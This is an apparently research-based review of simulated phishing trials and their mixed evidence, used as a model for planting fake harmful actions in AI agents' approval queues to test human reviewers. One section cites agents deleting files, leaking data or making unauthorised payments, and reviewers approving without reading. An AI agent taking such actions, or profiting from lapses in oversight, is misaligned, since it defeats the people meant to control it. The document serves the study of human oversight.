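# Simulated phishing as a precedent for covertly testing the people who approve AI agents' actions

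## What is a phishing simulation, and what would its counterpart be for reviewers of AI agents?

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trusted source, so that the recipient will click a link, log in to a fake website or hand over data. The false story in the message is called the lure, for example that a colleague has shared a document, the vacation policy has changed or a password is about to expire. Many organisations run simulated phishing campaigns, in which they send messages of this kind to their own staff. The link leads to a page the organisation controls, so clicking it does no damage to anyone's computer, and the organisation records who clicked.

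Some researchers now propose using the same method to test people who review the actions of AI agents. These agents are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands or send payments, and companies often ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Inserting a fake harmful action among the real ones would show whether that person is still reading them. Nearly two decades of simulated phishing have provided a lot of experience with this kind of covert test, some of it discouraging.

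### How a campaign runs

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes in unusual detail a fairly typical programme that UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, ran in 2023. About once a month for eight months, the centre used a commercial platform to send each of nearly 20,000 employees a fake phishing email.

The designer of a campaign first chooses the lures. The centre used ten messages. Some warned of a problem with the recipient's account or password, some offered a shared work document, and others announced changes to vacation, benefits, the dress code or the evacuation plan. One claimed that the recipient had a traffic or parking violation. The designer must also decide what counts as failing, which in this campaign was clicking the link.

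Next, the security team has to get the fake past the organisation's mail filter, which should block it just as it would a real phish. The team does this by putting the message on an allowlist, a set of exceptions that the filter lets through. In two of the eight months, however, a faulty setting led the filter to quarantine nearly all the fakes addressed to one group of employees. In some early campaigns, Microsoft's scanner followed the links to check them, and each visit looked like an employee's click until the researchers removed the traffic from Microsoft's addresses. The allowlist also lets a fake reach people who might never have received a real phish with the same wording.

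Then the team sends the message and the platform logs what recipients do. At UC San Diego Health, the log recorded who viewed the email, who clicked, how many seconds each clicker spent on the page that followed and whether they pressed the button at the end of it. *Technical Volume 2* (2023), a security guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), recommends that organisations also count the people who report the message as suspicious, ideally through a button in the email program. The failure rate is the share of recipients who take the unsafe action, usually clicking the link, and the reporting rate is the share who report the message. If 1,000 people receive a fake, 100 click and another 50 report it, the failure rate is 10% and the reporting rate is 5%. The remaining 850 may have recognised the fake, ignored it or been on holiday.

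Most programmes use embedded training, which means that employees who fall for a simulated phish, and only those employees, are immediately shown teaching material. At UC San Diego Health, some employees got a static page of tips, and others got a set of questions and answers to work through. For some of these employees, the page also reproduced the email they had just clicked on and pointed out its warning signs. A control group saw only an ordinary "page not found" error.

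Employees knew that simulations took place but not when. Apart from the training page, the centre did no debriefing, the practice of telling people after a test that they were deceived, how and why. Someone who deleted the fake message unread might never learn that it was a test.

### Where the practice came from

Embedded training began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues presented it in 2007 in *Protecting People from Phishing*. They compared two versions of it in the laboratory with the standard practice of emailing people security notices, and embedded training worked better. The group wrote in its slides that people could learn from training material on the web "if only we could get them to read them". A fake phish was a way to put the material in front of people during their normal use of email (CyLab Usable Privacy and Security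 Laboratory, 2009).

The project also drew on a theory of learning. In *PhishGuru*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the project, Kumaraguru (2009) argued that the best time to teach is the "teachable moment" right after someone falls for an attack. The learner has made a real decision and gets the correction immediately. The team's leader similarly said in *Scientific American* that knowing about phishing in the abstract did not seem to protect people, but experiencing it first-hand might make a lesson stick. The lessons were short cartoons in which a character called PhishGuru gave advice.

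*Spear phishing* (2014), an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, pointed out that the participants in the early studies were students playing a role and imagining what they would do if the message turned up in their own inbox. This weakens the early evidence and the work based on it. Kumaraguru later ran field trials at a Portuguese company and at Carnegie Mellon, but the large controlled trials on ordinary employees came after those and were much less encouraging.

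An offshoot of the project trains people without sending them simulated phishing emails. When a real phishing site is taken down, people who click on the old link normally get an error message. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, instead showed them a training page with material from PhishGuru.

### Why organisations run campaigns now

Many organisations run phishing simulations because an outside body expects them to. HHS advises medium and large healthcare organisations to consider simulating phishing at least monthly for the entire workforce, with extra campaigns for higher-risk departments such as finance. It calls simulation the most effective way to train people to detect an attack, and repeats the claim in a one-page companion, *Cybersecurity Workforce Training for Large Healthcare Organizations*. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *New York DFS Issues Guidance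 on Ransomware Prevention and Response*, New York's financial regulator tells companies in its ransomware guidance to hold periodic phishing exercises, test whether employees click on links and attachments in fake emails, and retrain them as necessary.

Insurers also ask about phishing simulations. The *Supplemental Questionnaire* for CyberEdge, AIG's cyber-insurance policy, has one box to tick if the applicant tests its employees with simulated phishing at least annually, and another if fewer than 15% of them fell for the last test. An applicant can get below 15% by training its staff or by sending easier fakes. AIG also offers simulations for up to 10,000 employees to customers whose premium is high enough. A multi-billion-dollar industry has grown up around these demands, according to Ho and colleagues, and UC San Diego Health's stated reasons for its own programme included compliance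 with outside regulation.

A regulator or an insurer can easily check that a campaign took place, but it is harder to tell whether the campaign did any good, partly because "good" can mean several things.

### Measuring, teaching and deterring

Organisations use the same fake email for three purposes, and they tend to run them together.

One purpose of a phishing simulation is to measure vigilance. HHS suggests tracking the percentage of users who prove susceptible in internal campaigns, as a benchmark for improvement over time. To serve as a measure, the fake messages have to resemble the attacks staff face, be comparable from one round to the next, and test people as they ordinarily behave.

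Another purpose of a phishing simulation is to teach, as Kumaraguru's was meant to do. The click then matters mainly because it triggers a lesson, so employees learn nothing from a campaign in which nobody clicks. A simulation can also measure without teaching. UC San Diego Health logged the clicks of employees in its control group, as it did for everyone else, but gave them no training.

The remaining purpose is to deter carelessness. If any message might be a test, employees have a reason to look twice at all of them. Deterrence, if it works, therefore affects even people who have never failed a simulation, but it depends on their knowing that simulations happen. It may also depend on what consequences they expect if they fail. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their employment, so they had little to fear from failing except embarrassment. By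 contrast, Ho and colleagues mention an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which some employees received only "deterrent emails" that warned of consequences for failing again.

The three purposes conflict in practice. Announcing that a campaign will run this month may make everyone more attentive, which helps deterrence but spoils a measurement of ordinary vigilance. Explaining the trick to all staff afterwards teaches them well, but the same lure can't then be used on them again. A programme can also succeed at one purpose and fail at another. For example, a fake email might accurately measure how many people click without making any of them less likely to click next time. Anyone judging simulated phishing therefore has to say which purpose they are judging it for, and the same will apply to any test modelled on it.

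### Agents, approval queues and the people who watch them

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, choosing at each step which tool to use and how, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to fix a fault in a website might read the error logs, edit four files, install software and restart a server. This freedom also creates risks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents may delete files without saying so, send sensitive information outside the organisation or make payments that nobody authorised. They add that testing before release cannot cover every case, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible system might take. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is working.

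An AI agent usually needs approval for any action that its settings do not already permit. The software holds the action back and shows a person what the agent proposes, often a single command with a line of explanation. The action runs only if the person allows it; otherwise the agent has to stop or find another way. The proposed actions waiting for a decision make up the approval queue, and the person who allows or refuses them is the reviewer. The reviewer may be an employee whose job is to watch agents that work for others, but very often it is the user who set the task and wants it finished.

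Reviewers who are supposed to judge every dangerous step drift into approving without reading, for reasons that have little to do with laziness. The agent asks again and again, and after enough harmless requests people stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues and others call approval fatigue. To judge one command properly, a reviewer may also need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, and which tools it called with what settings, and the agent produces all this faster than anyone can take it in. Reviewers then fall back on shortcuts. Experienced software developers, for instance, treat the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code which passes its tests must be correct. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, also makes reviewers more likely to approve.

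*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. Its evidence comes partly from developers' own accounts of their work and partly from older research on other kinds of automation. But the mechanism is familiar. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less ready that operator is when something goes wrong. A better agent makes fewer harmful proposals, so its reviewer less often finds that reading them was worthwhile.

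### A planted proposal

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to maintain its website. One morning, the reviewer gets forty requests to do things like read a log, update a software library, run tests or restart a test server. One request, some time after the thirtieth, is to delete the live database that holds customers' orders. The shop's security team wrote this request, made it look like the agent's, and ensured that it would not run even if the reviewer approved it.

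The counterpart for reviewers of AI agents is a planted proposal, a fake harmful action placed in a real approval queue to test the reviewer. Its parts correspond fairly closely to those of a phishing campaign.

| Step | Simulated phishing | Planted proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the fake | A lure, such as a change in vacation policy | A harmful action, such as deleting the production database |
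| Getting it to the person | An exemption from the mail filter | An exemption from any rule that would block the command automatically |
| Keeping it harmless | The link leads to the organisation's own page | The approve button has no connection to the database |
| Keeping the log | Views, clicks and reports | Approvals, refusals and the time each one took |
| Giving feedback | A training page after a click | A message after the decision |

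The scoring differs slightly. Many people who receive a suspicious email ignore it, but a reviewer must approve or refuse each proposed action, such as deleting a database. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer approves. It can describe a single reviewer who has seen enough harmful proposals for the percentage to be meaningful, whereas a phishing failure rate describes a group of people, most of whom saw one message each.

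There will seldom be enough real harmful proposals to calculate that number. If the shop's agent behaves well for months, the log will show thousands of approvals and hardly any refusals, and it will look much the same whether the reviewer studied each command or approved it while talking on the phone. The time stamps might give a hint. A more direct way to find out is to plant a request whose right answer is already known, which means deceiving the reviewer.

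## Does training staff with simulated phishing make them harder to fool?

One way to test this is to send staff a fake phishing email, train the people who fall for it and then send another. *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) describes how New York State tried this in 2005 on nearly 10,000 employees. In the first round, 17% clicked the link and 15% began to enter personal information. The people who clicked got a reprimand from the state's chief information officer and a message about the dangers of phishing. When the state sent the same employees another fake two months later, 14% clicked, but only 8% began to enter information.

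The reprimand may have worked, or the second email may just have been less convincing. Differences between lures could easily explain the improvement. The weakest of the ten lures that UC San Diego Health used fooled about 2% of recipients, and the strongest fooled 31%. A security team that sent a strong lure first and a weak one later would see its failure rate fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything.

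Comparing trained and untrained employees on the same email avoids this problem, but only people who click get embedded training, so the trained employees are the ones who have already proved easy to fool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the comparison can be, using data from 17 campaigns that a large American university ran on 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake, and had therefore seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for employees who had not clicked.

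Employees who had seen the training page had twice the risk of being fooled as those who had not, a gap of almost 11 percentage points. Much of that gap existed before anyone saw the page. When Hydari and colleagues adjusted for people's histories and for stable differences between them, the gap shrank to between 1.4 and 7.1 points, depending on the method. Even the adjusted gap does not isolate the page's effect, because the university showed the page to everyone who clicked, so there was no group of clickers who hadn't seen it to compare them with.

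A randomised control group solves both problems. Before anyone clicks, the organisation randomly assigns staff to two groups. People in one group see a training page if they fall for a fake email, and people in the other see something else. The organisation sends both groups the same emails and compares their failure rates. Random assignment makes the groups about equally gullible at the start, and a change of lure affects them both. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even people who never click, because selecting only those who saw or finished the training would bring back the selection problem.

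### A small benefit at UC San Diego Health

The trial that Ho and colleagues analysed randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. After clicking a lure, people in four of the groups saw a training page, of a different kind for each group, and people in the control group saw the error page. The trial also randomly split each group into four tracks, each with its own sequence of lures, so every lure went to some people in all five groups. In the first month, before anyone had seen training, the groups failed equally often.

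Over the whole trial, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The failure rates in the table are simple averages over the ten lures. The other columns show what people did with the training page.

| What people saw after clicking | Failure rate | Pages closed at once | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error page (control group) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General tips | 12.2% | 40% | 33% |
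| General questions and answers | 11.9% | 51% | 16% |
| Tips about the email they had clicked on | 12.0% | 37% | 24% |
| Questions and answers about that email | 12.1% | 44% | 24% |

If the centre sent 1,000 of these emails to untrained staff, it could expect about 138 clicks. It could still expect about 120 if it sent the same number to the trained groups, and an attacker may need only one.

The benefit also varied by email. About 1% of the trained groups clicked on a fake warning about a stolen password, compared with 3.4% of the control group. On the vacation-policy email, which fooled the most people, the control group's failure rate was 31.0%, and the trained groups' rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%.

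Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that controlled for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and how often each person had failed before. The odds ratio was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The odds of failing are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. An odds ratio of 0.905 means that the trained groups' odds were 9.5% lower than the control group's, not that their probability of failing was 9.5% or 9.5 percentage points lower. If an email fools 30% of untrained staff, their odds of failing are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.905 gives odds of 0.39, which correspond to a probability of 28%. If an email fools only 2% of untrained staff, the same odds ratio lowers the probability to 1.8%.

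The effect of training is small by either estimate. Applied to the control group's average of 13.8%, the odds ratio implies a fall of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in the raw figures. The estimates may differ because the model adjusts for earlier failures, which would remove part of the training's effect if training prevented some of those failures.

The 1.7-point figure understates the page's effect on the people who saw it, because it averages them with people who had not seen it. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, so in the second month about nine in ten members of the "trained" groups had received no training. By the end, 56% of employees had failed at least once.

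But an organisation that buys embedded training gets the average effect. The method assumes that people who avoid one fake email do not need the lesson. The trial gave little support to that assumption, because hundreds of employees avoided seven fakes in a row and then fell for the eighth.

The centre's annual security course seems to have done even less. It consisted of videos and quizzes, with a heavy emphasis on phishing. Every employee had to take it, so there was no control group, and Ho and colleagues instead compared employees by how recently they had finished it. Earlier studies had found that scores on security quizzes rise after a course and drop back within a few months, so employees who had just finished the course should have done better than those who took it long ago.

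Employees who were overdue for the course failed about as often as those who had completed it in the past month. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of failing were multiplied by 0.998, a change that was not statistically significant. Even if the change were real, it would mean that people became slightly harder to fool as time passed, the opposite of what we would expect if the course helped and its effect wore off.

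This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because a course that gave everyone a permanent benefit would produce the same flat line as a course that did nothing. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, given how quickly the knowledge faded in earlier studies.

### Hardly anyone read the lesson

One likely reason embedded training did so little is that people did not read it. Employees closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately, depending on the format. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters within a minute. A few of the visits recorded as lasting zero seconds may have come from browsers that block the timing script, but employees completed the training, by reaching the end and pressing the button, in only 24% of sessions.

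Ho and colleagues found no sign that employees had grown tired of the lessons after several months. Employees completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones, and most never engaged with the training to begin with.

A minority of employees finished a lesson, and their later results differed by training format. Among employees assigned to the question-and-answer format, those who completed at least one lesson had lower odds of failing later than those who saw a lesson but didn't complete it (odds ratio 0.809). Among those assigned to the static pages of tips, each additional completed lesson was associated with higher odds of failing, by a factor of 1.185.

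Staff were not randomly assigned to finish a lesson, so the results don't establish that interactive training works or that static training backfires. To complete the interactive lesson, a person had to answer every question about a fake email during a working day. Someone willing to do that is probably careful with email anyway, and might have clicked less often afterwards even if the questions had been unrelated to phishing.

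Selection could also explain the bad result for static pages. Employees can complete several lessons only if they have failed several times, so those who do are an unusually gullible group. The model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but a count taken over a few months is a crude measure of how easy someone is to fool. Completing a static page also takes little more than pressing a button at the bottom, and some people may press any button they see, whether it is on a training page or in a phishing email.

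Ho and colleagues think that selection does not fully explain the result. If conscientious people both finish lessons and click less, they argue, then people who finished a static lesson should also have clicked less, but they did not (the odds ratio for having completed at least one was 1.059, not significantly different from 1).

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the two formats selecting the same kind of person, and they may well not, because one takes much more effort than the other. Ho and colleagues leave open whether people who have to be pushed into finishing the training would also benefit.

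Comparing the randomised groups could in principle show whether the interactive format works much better than static tips, but too few people in this trial finished the interactive sessions. All four trained groups had failure rates within 0.3 percentage points of each other. However, because people completed only about a fifth of interactive sessions, even a real improvement among those who finished would barely change the group's average failure rate.

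The same comparison is evidence that the static pages did no harm overall. Whatever explains the odds ratio of 1.185, both groups of employees who might see those pages failed less often than the control group.

Another reason for caution about all these results is that nobody else can rerun the analysis to check it. The researchers have published their code, but the hospital does not allow them to release the data.

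### A trial in which training went with more failures

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial with a more worrying result. A company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT picked 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight fake emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Most of the emails linked to a website that prompted the reader for a password or similar details. The others had an attachment that prompted the reader to enable macros, small programs that can install malicious software.

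The trial tested several measures at once. Employees saw either no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning above the fake emails. Half of them got a training page if they fell for a fake. Employees who reported suspicious messages got one of two kinds of feedback. These options made 12 groups (3 × 2 × 2), with about 1,230 employees randomly assigned to each. Because the warnings and feedback were spread evenly across the trained and untrained halves, comparing the halves shows the effect of the training page.

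An outside specialist firm had designed the training page according to the usual recommendations. It told employees that they had failed an exercise, pointed out the clues in the email and offered a video and quizzes. Employees could close it at any time. It appeared after what Lain and colleagues call a dangerous action, such as submitting a password or enabling macros, not after a click alone.

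The half that got the training page did worse. It clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the untrained half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, against 2,155. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the rate of dangerous actions was roughly 4.6% with training and 3.7% without. The trained half took over a quarter more dangerous actions, though the rates differed by only about one percentage point.

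Employees in the trained half saw the training page only after their first mistake, so any harm it did could show up only in repeat mistakes. In that half, 801 employees clicked on two or more simulated phishing messages, compared with 647 in the untrained half. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Employees may have concluded that the company was looking after them and that clicking was therefore harmless. Some may have thought the page had just protected them from a real attack.

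The evidence for this comes from a questionnaire the researchers sent to 1,000 randomly chosen participants after the trial. Of those who remembered seeing the training page, 43% ticked an answer saying it had made them feel safe, and 40% ticked one saying the company was protecting them from bad emails.

That is weak evidence for the false-security explanation. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and even fewer can have remembered the training page. Their answers were anonymous and not linked to the click records, so we can't tell whether the people who felt safe were the ones who failed again. Employees can also feel protected by the IT department and still read email carefully. Lain and colleagues present this as one possible explanation, and later experiments have looked more closely at how the training page affects people.

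The result comes from a randomised comparison, so it does not depend on the explanation. It may be less applicable elsewhere, though, because two thirds of the participants saw a warning above every fake email, and the company did not put these warnings on real messages that its filter flagged as suspicious. Those employees may have learned to associate the warning with exercises, so they might later have behaved differently from staff in an ordinary programme.

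### Earlier and later null results

Caputo and colleagues ran their trial in 2011 at a medium-sized organisation based in Washington, DC. They sent 1,359 employees three fake emails, about three or four months apart. They randomly assigned each person to one of four training groups or a control group. The training pages all explained the clues in the email, but they differed in whether they stressed the danger to the employee or to colleagues, and in whether they described avoiding harm or causing it. People in the control group learned only that they had clicked on a phishing email.

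The researchers did more than most to keep the lures equally difficult. Before the trial, they asked 50 other employees to rate six emails from "extremely fake" to "extremely real" and chose three with the same average score.

This didn't work. The first email asked people to acknowledge changes to their timecards and fooled 60% of recipients, far more than the researchers had expected. For the remaining rounds, they wrote new emails that appeared to involve an outside source, and tested those on staff as well. The second email, which linked to what looked like a newspaper article, fooled 32%.

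Of the employees who clicked on the first email, 34% of those who then received training clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those who received none. The organisation's failure rate fell by nearly half because the second email was easier to recognise. Without a control group, the organisation could have credited the training.

The difference between 34% and 36% was not statistically significant, but the training may still have had an effect. Only 173 people in the control group had clicked on the first email, and a rough calculation from the published counts puts the effect of training anywhere between 11 percentage points fewer failures and 6 points more. A trial of this size could not have detected a benefit of 1.7 points, like the one at UC San Diego Health, or the harm that Lain and colleagues found.

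The Washington trial also produced an early hint that people were not reading the training. Some employees told the help desk that they thought the training page was part of the attack and closed it immediately. One wrote of having "killed the process using Task Manager". According to Vanderbilt University, where one of the researchers was dean of the business school, many employees left the page before they could have read it. Across the three rounds, many participants clicked on either every link or none.

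More recently, Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

### How good are the favourable studies?

Many studies have found that simulated phishing works, and they deserve the same scrutiny. The early laboratory experiments, such as Kumaraguru's, did include a comparison, and some also found that people remembered what they had learned for at least several days. But the participants had volunteered and had nothing else to do. Ho and colleagues note that people in one study's training groups spent 15 minutes on the material. At UC San Diego Health, the median employee spent ten seconds or less on it. Both sets of results could be right if a lesson helps mainly the people who study it.

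The early field studies were meant to test whether laboratory findings held outside the laboratory. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) reported that they did among employees of a Portuguese company. Ho and colleagues object that the study tracked failure rates over time without a true control group, so the rates may have improved because later phishing emails were easier to spot. Lain and colleagues point out that the early studies were smaller and shorter than their own, and that some had much less varied participants.

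A larger study, by Siadati and colleagues in 2017, handled the changing lures better. It covered eight months of campaigns at a company with 19,000 employees, each of whom received a random selection from 26 lures, so one strong email is much less likely to have distorted the result. But the study had no randomised untrained group, so the researchers had to estimate the effect of training with a statistical model. They concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how well the model separated the effect of training from the traits of the people who got trained, and the university data from Hydari and colleagues show how much difference that separation can make.

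In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) studied a little over 1,300 employees of 20 companies during 2024. The companies were all subsidiaries of one European holding company and shared its email systems and security training, so the study is closer to a test of one company with 20 departments than to 20 separate tests. Employees received more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails in total, with each person receiving at most one a month.

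In this programme, people who fell for a fake had to complete a short course before they could go back to their normal work. Tóth and colleagues hoped this would show whether training works if staff cannot just close the page, a question Lain's trial had left open.

The rate of unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year, about half the January rate. Tóth and colleagues attribute the drop to the training. It may have contributed, but every employee was in the same programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

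Several other things changed during the year. The low point in August came during the holiday season, when much of the staff was away and many fakes went unread. New employees, who arrived mostly in two waves, made up less than 10% of the workforce during those periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. The researchers also used 31 lures, with failure rates ranging from zero to 36%.

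The researchers randomly divided the staff into 30 groups and sent two of them the strongest lure, a fake notification from the project-management software Jira. If both groups received it in the same month, it alone would have added about 2.4 percentage points to that month's rate, more than half the size of the year's decline.

Tóth and colleagues defend their conclusion by pointing out that failures declined at a similar rate for all the psychological cues they had built into the emails, such as curiosity, fear or an apparently internal sender. This isn't reassuring, because emails with the same cues were not equally hard to spot. A request to sign a policy review and an invitation to a Zoom webinar had identical codes for every cue, yet the request fooled 7.2% of recipients and the invitation 0.6%.

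They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and infer that feedback made employees 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. That doesn't follow, because the effect of feedback depends on how many people would have failed again without it, and most people don't fail again anyway. In the Washington trial, 64% of the untrained employees who clicked on the first email did not click on the second. In Lain's trial, where half the staff got no training and the trained half did worse, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked on another fake email.

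None of this shows that compulsory training fails. Tóth and colleagues had already sorted the staff into 30 random groups, so they could have tested it properly with very little extra work by leaving some groups without the course as controls.

### What the controlled trials jointly support

In the two largest randomised trials with detailed results, the estimated effect of an embedded training page was between roughly one percentage point of harm and two points of benefit. The results of the smaller Washington trial are compatible with either. None of the controlled trials found anything like the halving of failures that a before-and-after comparison can produce, and they give little support to HHS's claim that simulation is the most effective way to train people to detect an attack.

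Training was associated with slightly fewer failures at the hospital and slightly more at the logistics company, and it is unclear why. The two organisations used different pages and emails and employed different kinds of people. Their control groups also differed a little, because those who clicked at the hospital got a puzzling error message, which may have taught some of them to be suspicious. If so, the hospital trial slightly underestimates the benefit of training. Averaging the two results would not help much, because an organisation about to start a programme wants to know which of the two workforces its own staff would resemble.

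The trials tested training pages that busy employees could ignore, and mostly did. They provide much less evidence about training that people complete. The hospital's interactive lessons are the most promising lead, but only a trial that gets a broad range of employees to finish them could show whether the lessons helped or the people who chose to finish them were already harder to fool.

The three trials also did not test whether the fake emails themselves keep staff on their guard, which is an assumption behind the argument for deterrence. Their control groups got no training but received the same fake emails as everyone else, so any such effect would benefit both groups and would not show up in a comparison between them. Measuring it would take a group of employees who receive no simulated phishing until the final round.

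## Why can feedback after a failed test teach nothing or do harm, and what works better?

A training page offers a lesson, shows employees that they have just been fooled, and may make them worry about who else knows. Most trials so far have tested these together, so any of them could have caused a small benefit or harm.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the different parts of feedback after a failed test. They worked with a Swiss company of about 60,000 employees that had run phishing simulations for years. Between August and October 2021, the company sent three fake emails over six weeks to each of 4,554 randomly chosen employees. Each email linked to a fake login page, and employees failed if they submitted details there.

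### The lesson and the reminder

The researchers randomly assigned the employees to nine groups of about 500. After a failure, employees got the company's usual training page immediately, an email the next morning that linked to the same page, or no training. Some groups also got warnings after a failure, some were promised a reward for reporting fakes, and the rest had neither.

The warning was an email that the security team sent the morning after a failure, copying the employee's manager. It said that the phishing message had been a simulation and that another failure would lead to compulsory training, but it gave no advice on recognising phishing. The company gave the control group no training, warning or reward, and did not tell them when they failed.

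The table covers only people who had failed at least once, because feedback could affect only them. The last two columns show how many of them clicked on more than one of the three fakes and how many submitted details more than once.

| Feedback after a failure | Employees who failed | Clicked more than once | Submitted details more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 127 | 52.0% | 31.5% |
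| Training page at once | 151 | 45.7% | 21.9% |
| Training email next morning | 146 | 37.0% | 13.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 33.1% | 15.4% |
| Training page and warning email | 143 | 37.1% | 14.0% |

Employees who saw the training page submitted details again less often than the control group. Those who got only the warning did not differ significantly from the trained group in how often they submitted details, and they clicked significantly less often.

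Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people to be careful. The warning and the training page both gave that reminder, though only the page included a lesson. This would also explain how training could help people who hadn't read it, as most of those interviewed admitted they hadn't.

However, the trial never tested a reminder on its own. Every reminder came with either training material or a threat of compulsory training, and the threat may have been what worked. The other groups provide a rough check. Among employees who got training, whether at once or the next morning, 16.9% of those who also got the threat submitted details again, compared with 17.8% of those who got neither the threat nor the promise of a reward. The small difference suggests that fear of compulsory training was not a powerful motive.

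The Washington trial's null result fits the reminder explanation, because Caputo and colleagues told even the people in their control group that they had clicked. But we would expect the same result if neither the reminder nor the lesson did anything. In a hospital experiment, Yeng (2026) primed some staff before they received a simulated phish. They seemed to click less, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

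The percentages in the table overstate the benefit of feedback to the company as a whole because they leave out the roughly three quarters of employees who never failed. Counting everyone, about 11.6% of the emails sent to the control group led someone to submit details, compared with 10.0% for the warning, 10.4% for the next-morning email and 12.3% for the immediate training page. The training-page figure is higher than the control group's because more people in the training-page group happened to fail a first time, before they had received any training. As at UC San Diego Health, the differences are only a percentage point or two.

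Reminders also wear off. Lain and colleagues suggest that earlier trials found no benefit because they left too much time between emails, three or four months in the Washington trial. In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues describe a study in which the gains from a full awareness programme were measurable after four months but gone by six. A passing reminder might fade much sooner. Fading could explain why training had no effect in some trials, but not why trained employees at the logistics company did worse than untrained ones, because forgetting a reminder should leave people where they started.

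### Compulsory lessons, rewards and a night's delay

Employees in the warned groups who failed twice had to take the training, and their managers checked that they did. Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit and concluded that compulsory training does not help the most susceptible employees.

The numbers are too small to support that. In the group that got only warnings, about 21 people failed at least twice, and two of them failed all three times. In the control group, 10 out of 40 did. Some of the 21 must have failed for the second time on the last email, so there was no later test on which the training could have helped them.

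Rewards also made no measurable difference. The company promised some employees a small gift, which turned out to be a box of chocolate, for correctly reporting a fake. They reported and fell for about as many fakes as the control group did. A more valuable prize might have had more effect.

Despite the theory of the "teachable moment", employees who learned of their mistake from an email the next morning submitted details again no more often than those who saw the page at once. Lain and colleagues describe the two as equally effective, but the trial can't show that. A rough calculation from their figures puts the advantage of waiting anywhere between zero and 17 percentage points.

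Besides coming later, the delayed lesson arrived in the employee's inbox, and supervisors had to make sure that people went through it within a week. Some of its apparent advantage might come from that pressure. But the result suggests that an organisation can wait until the next day to give the lesson without losing much of its benefit.

### Why the same people keep clicking

Hydari and colleagues found that employees at the university who had clicked on one fake phishing email were about twice as likely as others to click on the next. If lessons matter so little, repeated failures may have more to do with the people than with the feedback. Some employees may click on most things, perhaps because their jobs involve opening invoices from strangers. But the same gap would appear if the first click and the page that followed had changed how people behaved.

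The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a click is both the outcome researchers want to explain and what triggers the training. Past behaviour also influences the next click, and earlier training may already have changed that behaviour. Simply adjusting for people's click histories may therefore remove part of the training's effect from the estimate.

An obvious alternative, comparing each employee's behaviour after a click with the same employee's behaviour at other times, produces a large but spurious benefit from embedded training in these data. It suggests that a click followed by a training page makes people 8.8 percentage points less likely to click next time. The average employee received only about ten emails, so a single click noticeably raises that person's own average, and their click rate on the next email then tends to fall below that average even if the person has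 not changed.

Hydari and colleagues instead made two adjustments to their 192,840 records, each of which covers one employee's response to one email. To adjust for click histories, they used each employee's past behaviour to estimate how likely they were to click on each email, then gave unexpected responses more weight than expected ones. In the weighted data, employees' recorded histories should no longer predict whether they click, so clickers and non-clickers are easier to compare.

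The other adjustment is for lasting differences between people. Logs don't record how gullible someone is, so the researchers used possible indicators: whether the person clicked on the first email they received, their department and job status, and the mix of emails and training pages they encountered.

Without either adjustment, Hydari and colleagues estimate the effect of a click at 11.6 percentage points. Adjusting only for lasting differences lowers the estimate to 1.4 points, and making both adjustments lowers it to 7.1. The estimate with both adjustments is the higher of the two because the standard method of handling lasting differences does not work with weighted data, so they used a cruder version that does. They treat 1.4 points as a cautious lower bound and 7.1 as a plausible upper bound.

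They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, which they estimate account for 85–90% of the apparent effect of a click. That estimate uses the lower bound. At the upper bound, the two adjustments together remove only about 40% of the effect. Lasting differences clearly matter, but it is less clear that they explain most of the repeat clicking.

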